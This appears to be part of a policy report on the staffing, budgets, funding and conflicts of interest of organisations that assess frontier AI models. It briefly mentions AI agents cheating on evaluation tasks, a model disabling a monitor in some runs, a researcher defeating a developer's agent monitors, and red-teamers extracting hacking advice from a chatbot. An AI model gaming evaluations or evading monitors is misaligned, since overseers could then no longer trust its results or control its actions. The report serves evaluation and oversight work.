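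The table below covers one framework, one company, one risk report and one model. The team sizes and most of the times are assumptions. The times for model evaluations come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from the institute's first year. The eight weeks for a risk report are close to the 52 days METR took to review Anthropic's February report.

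| Task | Skills | Team and time | Computing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score a text | Risk management, close reading of legal wording, basic machine learning | 2 people, about 65 hours for the first scoring | A laptop | Public documents |
| Review compliance | Audit, law, interviewing, cyber security, machine learning | 5 people for 8 weeks | Secure devices, often the company's | Internal records, logs, staff |
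| Review a risk report | Machine learning, statistics, and the subject of the risk, such as biology | 4 people at half time for 8 weeks | Little, unless the team reanalyses data | Full report, raw results, its authors |
| Evaluate a model | Machine-learning engineering, experiment design, cyber security or biology | 4 or more people, from a few days to several weeks | Many model runs on isolated machines | The model with and without safeguards, and the final configuration |

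Few people have all the skills for even one of the last three tasks. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggests building "dream teams" out of people from an audit firm, a company that tests computer security, an AI safety non-profit and perhaps a university (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). The team members still have to work on the same evidence together. An auditor can confirm that a risk officer signed a test report without noticing that the test was too easy, while a machine-learning researcher may notice that but keep notes that would be of no use in a dispute. Pairing the two for important interviews and records takes more hours but avoids both problems.

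### How large the assessing bodies are

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the largest public bodies of this kind. In mid-2026 it reported £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a total of roughly 100 employees, which is probably too low because the institute also has policy and operations teams. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000. If 100 technical staff all earned that much, their salaries would total £14.5 million, or 22% of the budget. The rest has to cover other staff, outside experts, grants and running costs. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so its budget doesn't reflect all its resources.

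HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October. The period the money covers isn't clear, but over three years it would raise the institute's annual funding by about 60%.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is much smaller. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would require. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its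 staff. The staff ratio suggests CAISI has a few dozen people. The funding ratio looks low, since the British institute's £66 million is about $88 million, or nearly nine times CAISI's budget.

Reports differ on how many people supervise the most capable AI models for the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the unit. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays reporting by Politico, gives 37, and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a researcher's estimate of around 35. The differences are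 small and may come from when the staff were counted and who was included.

Reports differ on how fast the office is growing. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had a combined 71 people in August 2026, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring companies. AP may have mistaken existing staff for new hires, or it may have meant the planned posts, so the 38 shouldn't be added to either figure. The 40 new posts would bring the two units to about 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

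If the safety unit's 37 officials worked in teams of five, the size assumed above for a compliance review, they could examine seven companies at once, leaving two people for all other work. A regulator doesn't need a full team on every company, but it will have to choose which ones to examine closely. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts will help the Commission, but outside advisers can't replace full-time staff.

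In November 2026 METR's website listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a charity database, gives METR's operating budget for 2025 as about $8.2 million, which seems too low for its present size. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000, and 25 people at the bottom of that range would cost $7.2 million before METR paid anyone else.

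The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the think tank Brundage founded, develops standards for audits but doesn't carry them out. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. That target is about $464,000 per person per year ($13 million ÷ 28 person-years), a rough guide to what specialist staff cost an American non-profit even without a testing programme.

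### What makes a model evaluation expensive

Frontier evaluations have no established price. METR's accounts wouldn't provide one, because developers give it many free tokens (the fragments of text they charge for when someone uses a model). The prices below are therefore assumptions, chosen to show how the costs grow.

Long tasks are expensive because an AI agent usually rereads its earlier work at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens to the record, the agent reads this many in *n* steps:

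total tokens read = *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

An agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step and rereads all earlier steps each time reads about 1.3 million tokens in 50 steps and 125 million in 500, so ten times as many steps require almost a hundred times as much reading. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, the cost of reading rises from about $2.50 to $250 a run, not counting the text the agent writes. Discounts for repeated text and automatic summaries of old steps can reduce this cost considerably, but a summary may leave out something the agent needs.

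An assessor also has to run each task many times, because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. This matters most for rare behaviour. If a model disables a monitor in 5% of runs, an assessor who does ten runs has only a 40% chance of seeing it at all (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs. At $300 a run, this would cost $17,700 for one task, one model and one set of safeguards.

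Even automated tests depend on experts. In the AI Security Institute's method, specialists write the marking guides that a language model uses to grade answers, and the institute calibrates this grader against human scores. Expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model directly, takes so much effort that the institute usually tries each scenario only once.

An assessment also needs people to check whether apparent successes are real. For its assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents had cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on long tasks, so an assessor who counted only the automatic scores would have overrated the agents.

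Human comparisons can cost more than the model runs. The British institute uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours. Timing three professionals would take 60 hours, or $9,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. A study of whether AI helps beginners needs many more people. The hypothetical biological-weapons trial in the first section had 80 volunteers, and a reviewer would want 200 to rule out a doubling of the success rate. At an assumed $1,500 per volunteer for payment, supervision and materials, the larger trial would cost $300,000 instead of $120,000.

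The AI Security Institute planned to limit these costs by testing in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they revealed a worrying increase in ability, staff would spend another one to two weeks trying harder to bring the ability out, with some expert red teaming. Only a large jump or a serious finding would lead to the most intensive tests, which can include human trials and take several weeks. Tiered testing saves a lot of money when the early tests work, but if they miss a dangerous ability, the more intensive tests never take place. The institute called the reliability of the early tests an open question. An assessor who tests in tiers should therefore give a few models the full set of tests even when the automated results look harmless.

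### Budgets for three sizes of team

The three budgets below are worked examples in US dollars. Unless a source is named, every input is an assumption that readers can replace with their own. A working year has 44 weeks of 40 hours. A scorer, auditor, lawyer or administrator costs $250,000 a year with overheads, and a technical specialist costs $500,000. The technical rate is the middle of METR's advertised pay range, $394,500, plus a quarter for employer's costs and overheads, which comes to about $493,000 before rounding.

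The smallest team scores the twelve published frameworks once a year against SaferAI's 65 criteria and keeps the scores up to date.

| Work | Arithmetic | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| First scoring | 12 × 65 = 780 scores at 1 hour each | 19.5 |
| Blind second scoring of one in five | 156 hours | 3.9 |
| Resolving disagreements | Assumed | 4.0 |
| Handling developers' comments | 12 × 2 days | 4.8 |
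| Rescoring revised frameworks | 8 revisions × a quarter of 65 criteria × 1 hour | 3.3 |
| Collecting and dating documents | Half a day a week | 4.4 |
| Writing the report | Assumed | 4.0 |
| **Total** | | **43.9** |

This is one staff-year, but the desk needs at least two part-time people so that one can check the other's work. The desk costs $275,000 a year, including $25,000 for legal advice and publication. At AVERI's planned cost per person, it would cost about $490,000.

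The result depends mostly on the assumption that each score takes an hour. SaferAI's published explanations average about 130 words a score. An hour per score is plausible for someone who already knows the framework, but two hours would bring the total to about 71 person-weeks. The desk could reduce the work by using fewer criteria, but it would then find fewer specific gaps.

The second team does all of the desk's work, plus three compliance reviews and four risk-report reviews a year. Each compliance review needs three auditors or lawyers and two technical specialists for eight weeks. Each risk-report review needs three specialists and one analyst at half time for eight weeks.

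| Work | Auditors, lawyers and analysts | Technical specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring desk | 44 weeks | None |
| 3 compliance reviews | 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 weeks | 3 × 2 × 8 = 48 weeks |
| 4 risk-report reviews | 4 × 1 × 4 = 16 weeks | 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 weeks |
| **Total** | **132 weeks, or 3 staff-years** | **96 weeks, or 2.2 staff-years** |

Based on hours alone, the team needs 2.2 specialists, but it should employ three to cover machine learning, cyber security and biology. It also needs someone to manage security and operations. Each year, the three technical staff cost $1.5 million, four other staff cost $1 million, and secure rooms, devices, travel and a security test cost $300,000, for a total of $2.8 million.

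This budget leaves no spare time for incidents or for reviews that run late. A team that expects either should plan fewer reviews. It should also accept a compliance review only after the company has agreed to provide the records, since five people waiting for documents would cost about $40,000 a week (3 × $250,000 + 2 × $500,000, divided by 44).

The testing laboratory includes the review team and tests six models a year for cyber, biological and autonomy risks. It has four specialists for each kind of risk, four engineers who run the testing systems, two security engineers and two administrators.

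| Item | Arithmetic | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review team | As above | $2.80m |
| Technical staff | 18 × $500,000 | $9.00m |
| Administrators | 2 × $250,000 | $0.50m |
| Short automated tests | 6 models × 200 tasks × 10 runs × 2 configurations × $5 | $0.12m |
| Long agent tasks | 6 models × 30 tasks × 10 runs × 2 configurations × $300 | $1.08m |
| Practice runs to prepare the tests | The same again as both kinds of test | $1.20m |
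| Outside experts | 6 models × 10 people × 10 days × $1,500 | $0.90m |
| Timing professionals on new tasks | 15 tasks × 3 people × 40 hours × $150 | $0.27m |
| One human comparison trial | 200 people × $1,500 | $0.30m |
| Secure offices and equipment | Assumed | $1.00m |
| **Total** | | **$17.17m** |

The laboratory would have 27 staff and cost about $17 million a year, which is more than CAISI receives and about a fifth of the British institute's budget. Staff account for 70% of the cost and model runs for 14%, so free tokens would save the laboratory only $2.4 million a year.

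That balance could change quickly as tasks get longer. By the formula above, an agent task with just over three times as many steps costs about ten times as much. If the average long run cost $3,000 instead of $300, and the cost of practice runs rose in proportion, the model runs would cost $21.8 million and the whole laboratory $36.6 million. Ten runs per task would also miss most rare behaviour, so the laboratory would probably want more runs for its most important tasks, each at the higher cost.

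A public laboratory could spend much less on pay. At the British institute's ceiling of £145,000 (about $195,000), plus a quarter for overheads, the 18 technical staff would cost $4.4 million instead of $9 million. But the laboratory would have to recruit people who could earn far more elsewhere.

A new laboratory can save some engineering time with free software. The British institute publishes Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests, and METR has released Hawk, its system for running many of them in the cloud. But the laboratory still has to write new tasks, because developers may already have trained their models on the published ones.

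### Why capacity wears out

A laboratory that stops developing tests will soon be unable to say much about new models. Once a model completes the 32-step network attack on every attempt, assessors can no longer use the attack to distinguish it from a much stronger model. They need a harder task, which takes longer to build and to time. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch, agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Agents can already finish some of its tasks that would take people weeks. Timing three programmers on a single four-week task would use 12 person-weeks. The laboratory budget above allows 45 person-weeks for timing people on all 15 new tasks, which is enough for fewer than four tasks of this length.

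Assessors can partly avoid this by giving up exact comparisons with people. For a biological task, it may be enough to know that an expert considers the answer dangerous. METR also used companies' reports on how they use AI agents, and evidence from outside its tests. These sources don't go out of date in the same way, but they require closer access to the companies.

Staff are hard to keep because developers want the same people and can pay them more. Many of the British institute's employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, according to The New York Times, and some describe the job as a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, used the same phrase when he told Congress how CAISI should recruit. Short stays bring in recent knowledge of how developers work, but they also mean the assessor must constantly replace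 people.

Assessors can easily underestimate how much capacity they lose to turnover. If the laboratory's 18 technical staff stay for two years on average, nine leave every year. If each post stays empty for four months and the new person needs three more to become fully useful, the laboratory loses 9 × 7/12 = 5.25 staff-years annually, or 29% of its capacity. An average stay of four years would halve the loss. Assessors should therefore budget for written methods and for periods when two people share a job, even though neither produces a report.

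The EU has had particular trouble recruiting. Its rigid pay scales slow hiring, and the AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had also failed to fill the lead scientific adviser post after applications closed. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. The unit's new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has long experience of EU policy and a doctorate in neuroscience, but has not worked directly on AI safety. That may matter little if his technical staff have real influence, since much of the job is running investigations that will survive a legal challenge.

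Hiring by one assessor can also weaken another. One of the EU unit's early recruits came from the British institute. METR's staff list now includes Ryan Greenblatt, who was at Redwood during the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Such moves spread useful experience, but they don't increase the number of people able to do the work. METR has also increased that number by hiring researchers from doctoral programmes and turning contractors into permanent staff.

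An assessor can lose access to models even faster than it loses staff. The British institute has no regulatory power and depends on developers to let it test their models. In April 2026, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. It is unclear how much the institute learns about how models are made. It claims privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but The New York Times says its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Perhaps companies describe their methods in general terms but withhold the details.

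Political decisions can limit an assessor's usefulness even while its staff keep working, as happened at CAISI. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Transformer reports that the centre continued to test models. More money would not have made the results public.

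The laboratory in the budget spends $750,000 a month on its 18 technical staff whether or not they have a model to test. It should have agreements with several developers and other work for the gaps between tests, such as building new tasks or testing models whose weights anyone can download. The EU's legal powers should make access more dependable, but demanding access will help little if no staff are free to use it.

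### What a team can do without a laboratory

The team that scores frameworks needs no laboratory, and more computing would not help it determine whether a framework has a risk tolerance or whether a new version has dropped a commitment. A small team can do this as well as a large one if it has a careful second scorer.

A compliance team can do most of its work from records and interviews, without running a model. But reviewers can't tell whether a monitor works from a log showing that it was on. METR reports that one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the company's monitoring of AI agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. A review limited to documents would probably have missed these weaknesses.

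A compliance team can bring in specialists for such a test without building a laboratory. Showing that a safeguard fails takes much less effort than showing that it works, because one clear failure can be enough. The British institute's red team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice, though it had experience and software that a new team would lack. Even 59 failed attacks in a row would only just support a claim that fewer than 5% succeed, and only for the kinds of attack the team tried. A small team can therefore refute a strong claim about safeguards, but it should be cautious about confirming one.

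Reviewers of a risk report can find many faults from documents alone, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey. Reviewers without a laboratory can still ask the developer for a further test, set its method and pass mark in advance, and watch it run. This takes few of the reviewers' resources and is much better than accepting the original result, but they still rely on the developer to supply the right model and make a serious effort to bring out its abilities.

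A reviewer needs a laboratory when the conclusion depends on how thoroughly the model was tested, as with a claim that a model cannot help a beginner make a weapon. The reviewer then needs people who can try many methods and recognize when a model performed poorly because the test was poor.

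## Who pays assessors and how conflicts of interest are handled

Whoever funds a review team or testing laboratory can usually withdraw the funding, so an assessor may have its next contract or grant in mind when it decides how firmly to word a finding.

### Who pays now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation mentioned in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 run by outsiders, or just over two per card. The same few outsiders appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

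Most of the outside assessors' funding comes from a small group of charitable, corporate and government sources, and the study found it significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Some concentration beyond chance is expected, because richer funders normally support more evaluators, and it doesn't show that any funder influenced a result. But if one large funder withdrew, several assessors could run short of money at the same time.

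The study could trace only the money that evaluators and funders disclose. It may therefore overstate how independent outside evaluators are, if some received undisclosed fees from developers, and how concentrated the funding is, if some small donors were not disclosed. A count of evaluations also gives an afternoon's automated test the same weight as a review that took weeks. Developers could fix much of this with little effort by listing next to each result who ran the test, who paid for it and whether the evaluator received free computing. They should also list who wrote the test, because an independent assessor may well be running one that the developer designed. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* notes that the line between developing and conducting an evaluation is sometimes blurred.

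### Six ways to pay

| Source of money | Who can withdraw it | Likely effect on the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | The developer, after any review | A reason to please the client |
| Pooled industry fund | Any contributor, or all of them together | Less reason to please one developer, more to please the industry |
| Levy collected by a regulator | The legislature or the regulator | Freedom to criticise developers, but dependence on the regulator |
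| Public budget | Legislators and ministers | Freedom to criticise developers, but less to embarrass the government |
| Philanthropy | A few large donors | A pull towards the risks that donors care about |
| Insurers | The insurer | A reason to be accurate, but only about losses the policy covers |

In other industries, companies normally pay their own assessors. Illinois has chosen the same arrangement for its annual audits of AI developers, who must themselves "retain" the auditor, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, defends charging fees. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, at least until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms.

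Fees can also support an assessor on a scale that charity rarely does. LMArena (2026), which compares models using the preferences of millions of users, reported that its paid evaluation service had reached an annualised $30 million within four months. It names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. LMArena measures models' usefulness rather than their safety, but a safety assessor funded this way would face similar incentives. LMArena has to keep the goodwill of companies whose models it compares, and its investors, who put in $150 million, presumably expect its sales to grow.

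A developer cannot stop paying a levy unless the law changes. The closest model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies and gets its money from compulsory fees on those companies and on brokers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage proposes an equivalent for AI that could pay its staff more than the government does, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. A regulator could use a levy to fund such a board, the assessments themselves, or both.

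Public budgets protect an assessor from developers but not from politicians, as CAISI found when the administration stopped it from publishing. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, made five grants in the first half of 2026 to address two weaknesses of public assessors: they often lack the means to test models well, despite having the authority, and governments can dismantle them. Founders Pledge says that CAISI, the British institute and the EU's AI Office all need outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. Public and charitable money are therefore less separate than they appear in the table.

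Charitable funding can also disappear quickly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that Redwood Research's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. These figures probably exaggerate the drop in funding, because a charity may record all of a multi-year grant in the year it receives it. Redwood also had $6.5 million in assets left, enough for about two years at its 2024 rate of spending, and it was still doing important work in 2026. But an assessor with smaller reserves might have had to close or accept a developer's fees on poor terms.

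Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate assessments, but only of the losses they would have to cover. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $100 million. If the developer's model causes $100 billion in damage, the insurer pays 0.1% of it. The insurer would pay for a good assessment of ordinary failures but care much less about the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Governments could change this by making developers liable for more and requiring them to insure against it, though it isn't clear that any insurer could cover losses that large.

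### What research on auditors shows

Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s, is the standard example of how fees can compromise an auditor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. The paper adds that empirical work on financial auditing shows that such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour.

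Research on whether consulting fees compromise financial auditors' independence is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought more consulting from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts, a possible sign of manipulated accounts. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. One explanation is that auditors also fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and these fears are greatest when a client is about to collapse.

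Both studies compare companies that bought more consulting with companies that bought less. They can't show what would happen if companies stopped choosing and paying their auditors, since nearly all listed companies do both. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Some plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Auditors chosen and paid by the plants often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then reduced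 their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, these improvements can't be attributed to the central pool alone, and the repeated measurements may have mattered just as much.

AI assessors may not respond in the same way. A judgement that a risk report is convincing is harder to check than a chimney measurement, which a second team can repeat. AI assessors also have few potential clients, and no settled standards to cite when a client complains. If every client pays the same fee, losing one reduces revenue by 0.25% for an accounting firm with 400 clients and by 25% for an AI assessor with four. These averages can mislead, because one partner or local office of a large firm may depend heavily on a single client. Still, the differences suggest that client fees threaten independence more in AI assessment than in accounting. Many AI assessors take no fees, however,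 and the research on auditors has little relevance to them.

### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie want to break the link between developer and assessor with a pooled AI Assessment Fund. The leading companies would each pay in, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. With capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion at the time, each would have paid

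0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million, up to 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

Koivula and Tlaie compare this to what a large American company pays for its financial audit. Even the smallest contribution would pay for three of the review teams costed in the previous section, and philanthropists could add more.

An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and choose and pay the assessors. It would also set eligibility conditions for assessors, such as experience in red teaming and good security, and approve assessment methods. An assessor that worked with only one company would have to stop assessing it after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

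Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. In *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025), the Forum reported giving more than $5 million to 11 recipients after calls for proposals in areas such as biosecurity, cyber security and the evaluation of AI agents. Competing developers can evidently pool money, but paying for research threatens them much less than paying someone to investigate them.

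One of the plan's weak points is that capital spending is a poor measure of who should pay. A developer that rents its computing may have little capital spending, while a cloud company may spend tens of billions on data centres that other developers use. A developer that rents $10 billion of computing and spends $1 billion on buildings and equipment might owe only $500,000. Spending on computing, rented or owned, would be a fairer basis, although companies regard that figure as commercially sensitive.

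Contributions would also be voluntary. A company that disliked a report could leave, and if two or three large contributors left together, the fund might have to cut its assessments of everyone. Five-year commitments that companies can't cancel would help. A law requiring contributions would help more, but it would turn the fund into a levy.

The proposal also barely covers access. The fund may choose the assessor, but the company still controls access to its building, models and staff. A company that can reject assessors until the fund sends one it likes keeps most of its power to choose. Contributors should therefore agree in advance to admit any qualified assessor unless they can show a specific security problem.

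Rotation could be difficult, since Brundage and colleagues describe only a few specialised private evaluators, often focused on particular risks. It could also lose useful knowledge of a company. METR's review of Anthropic's August report was better because METR already knew the company's earlier arguments. The fund could replace the individuals on a team instead of the whole organisation, or have a second assessor check the first one's work every few years.

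An assessor that the fund rejected would have few other customers, so whoever writes the eligibility rules would have a lot of influence, and industry would help write them. The fund should give reasons for excluding an assessor and let it appeal to someone whom the contributors didn't appoint.

### Conflicts that remain without fees

METR takes no money from AI companies, yet it says its relationships with them affected its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR let each of the four companies withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, and set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

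That last choice might have been right anyway, since an assessor shouldn't publish claims it can't defend. But METR presents it as an example of how its need for good relations affected its judgement, and METR probably didn't hold flattering claims to the same standard. METR deserves a lot of credit for admitting this. Assessors that don't discuss this presumably face the same pressure.

Because developers control access, an assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable even if nobody pays for the assessment. OpenAI's framework promises outside evaluation only if the company deems it warranted, and Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 25% on that criterion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The same report says that SecureBio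 agreed to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in five business days and got four, although the standard SecureBio follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Free computing adds to this dependence. METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". The tokens are probably the smaller part of the problem, because a large donor could pay for them but couldn't buy an assessor access to an unreleased model.

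Owning shares in the developer being assessed is a more familiar conflict. Koivula and Tlaie note that assessors often come from AI companies and may be unable to sell their shares until some time after they leave. Someone with $1 million in a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if a harsh report lowered their value by 10%. Anthropic's policy doesn't allow reviewers of its risk reports to have this conflict, and Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from working on its evaluation. Organisations can hold shares too. Epoch AI's *Our funding* says the research group invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. This matters less for Epoch, which mostly studies trends in AI, but an assessor of individual developers should avoid such investments.

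Conflicts of interest are harder to handle when an assessor does other business with the developer. Accenture, one of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. According to NPR, neither company's press release about the evaluation addressed the possible conflict. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could easily meet that standard because it is a huge firm with many other clients, but it could still lose a profitable line of business if it reported that Anthropic's models were unsafe. A better rule would be based on how much an assessor stands to lose from a bad finding. Accenture's position resembles Arthur Andersen's at Enron more closely than anything at METR does, though nobody has shown that this has affected Accenture's work.

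A conflict can also make an assessor too harsh. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models that compete with Anthropic's own. If Hugging Face became an evaluator, readers might reasonably question its criticisms as well as its praise.

The prospect of a later job with a developer is probably the hardest conflict to prevent. A researcher who hopes to join Anthropic next year has a reason not to antagonize its staff now. Barring assessors from joining a company for a year after assessing it would reduce the temptation, but it would make recruiting assessors even harder. A less restrictive rule would require staff to report any job talks with a developer immediately and stop working on its assessment.

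Personal ties are just as common. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent or large enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

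Gyges's conclusion goes too far, though he is right about authority and right that a financial auditor couldn't work this way. Less than two months after he wrote, METR reported that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much its research was speeding up. A captured assessor would be unlikely to publish that, though we can't tell from one critical report what METR would do with a much more damaging finding. But most people without ties to AI companies lack the knowledge to do this work, so excluding everyone with friends at a developer would leave very few assessors.

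### Earlier advice: the case of G42

SaferAI ranked G42's framework third of twelve after helping to shape it. When G42 announced the framework, it credited METR and SaferAI with insights that "helped shape the governance and risk mitigation strategies."

SaferAI's advice could have raised G42's score without any favouritism. SaferAI had already rated companies in 2024, so its advisers had a settled view of what a good framework contains. A developer that took their advice would do well when SaferAI applied similar criteria. G42's unusually high score for its management committee on AI risk could reflect a real strength, SaferAI's advice, or both. Whatever the explanation, G42 had help from its assessor that the other developers may not have had.

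SaferAI could have asked an outsider with no advisory role at G42 to score the company's framework too, and published both scores. At the pace assumed in the previous section, this would have taken less than two weeks. This approach seems better than forbidding assessors to advise developers, since early frameworks improved partly because experts helped with them. A stricter rule is reasonable for compliance reviews, because finding a commitment unworkable could reflect badly on whoever suggested it.

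METR's conflict is less direct. It introduced the idea behind these policies in 2023, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) still listed advising companies on them among its projects. METR has no known financial stake in their success, but it would be natural for it to want its idea to work. This possible bias matters more when METR judges whether frameworks in general are useful than when it checks the arithmetic in a risk report.

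### The rules assessors set themselves

| Organisation | Money from developers | Rules it states | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | No donations from frontier AI companies' employees; discloses remaining conflicts in its reports | Free tokens, need for access, social ties |
| AVERI | No cash | No donor provides a majority of its funding | Donations from developers' staff; offers of free computing |
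| Apollo Research | Fees at market price | Pay never depends on the result; no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates; staff with a financial interest step aside | Clients can take their business elsewhere |

METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which it repeats in *Why donate?*, also covers gifts made at those employees' direction. AVERI (the auditing institute that Brundage founded) accepts money from these companies' non-executive employees and former staff. This policy has some merit, because a worried employee may want stronger audits more than anyone. But employees and former employees often own shares in the companies, so METR's rule is safer, though as worded it doesn't clearly cover former employees who still have shares.

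AVERI's other donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance firm that could benefit if audits became common. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free computing credits. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) reports that AVERI accepts such credits but no cash from developers. Since AVERI isn't a regular auditor, these interests could affect its recommendations more than its findings.

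Apollo's rules guard well against corrupt bargains, such as a bonus for a good result, but they can't address the risk that a client won't hire Apollo again. Apollo could reduce that risk by publishing the share of its income that comes from each developer, so that readers know how much losing a client would hurt it.

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, the minimum standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. It includes questions about conflicts of interest and working conditions, and is the reason the public knows how little time SecureBio had. Brundage, whose staff helped write AEF-1, calls it an early "bronze standard". Evaluators answer the questions themselves, so someone else should occasionally check their answers.

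In November 2025, METR said that each of its three main areas of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. According to its list of updates, by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Commitments may cover several years, so this is not an annual budget. Its listed supporters include The Audacious Project, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office.

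METR has so many supporters that it could probably survive losing any one of them, and it can criticise a developer without worrying about meeting its own payroll. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says it must compete directly with AI companies for staff to judge their increasingly complex safety arguments. In 2026 she said METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

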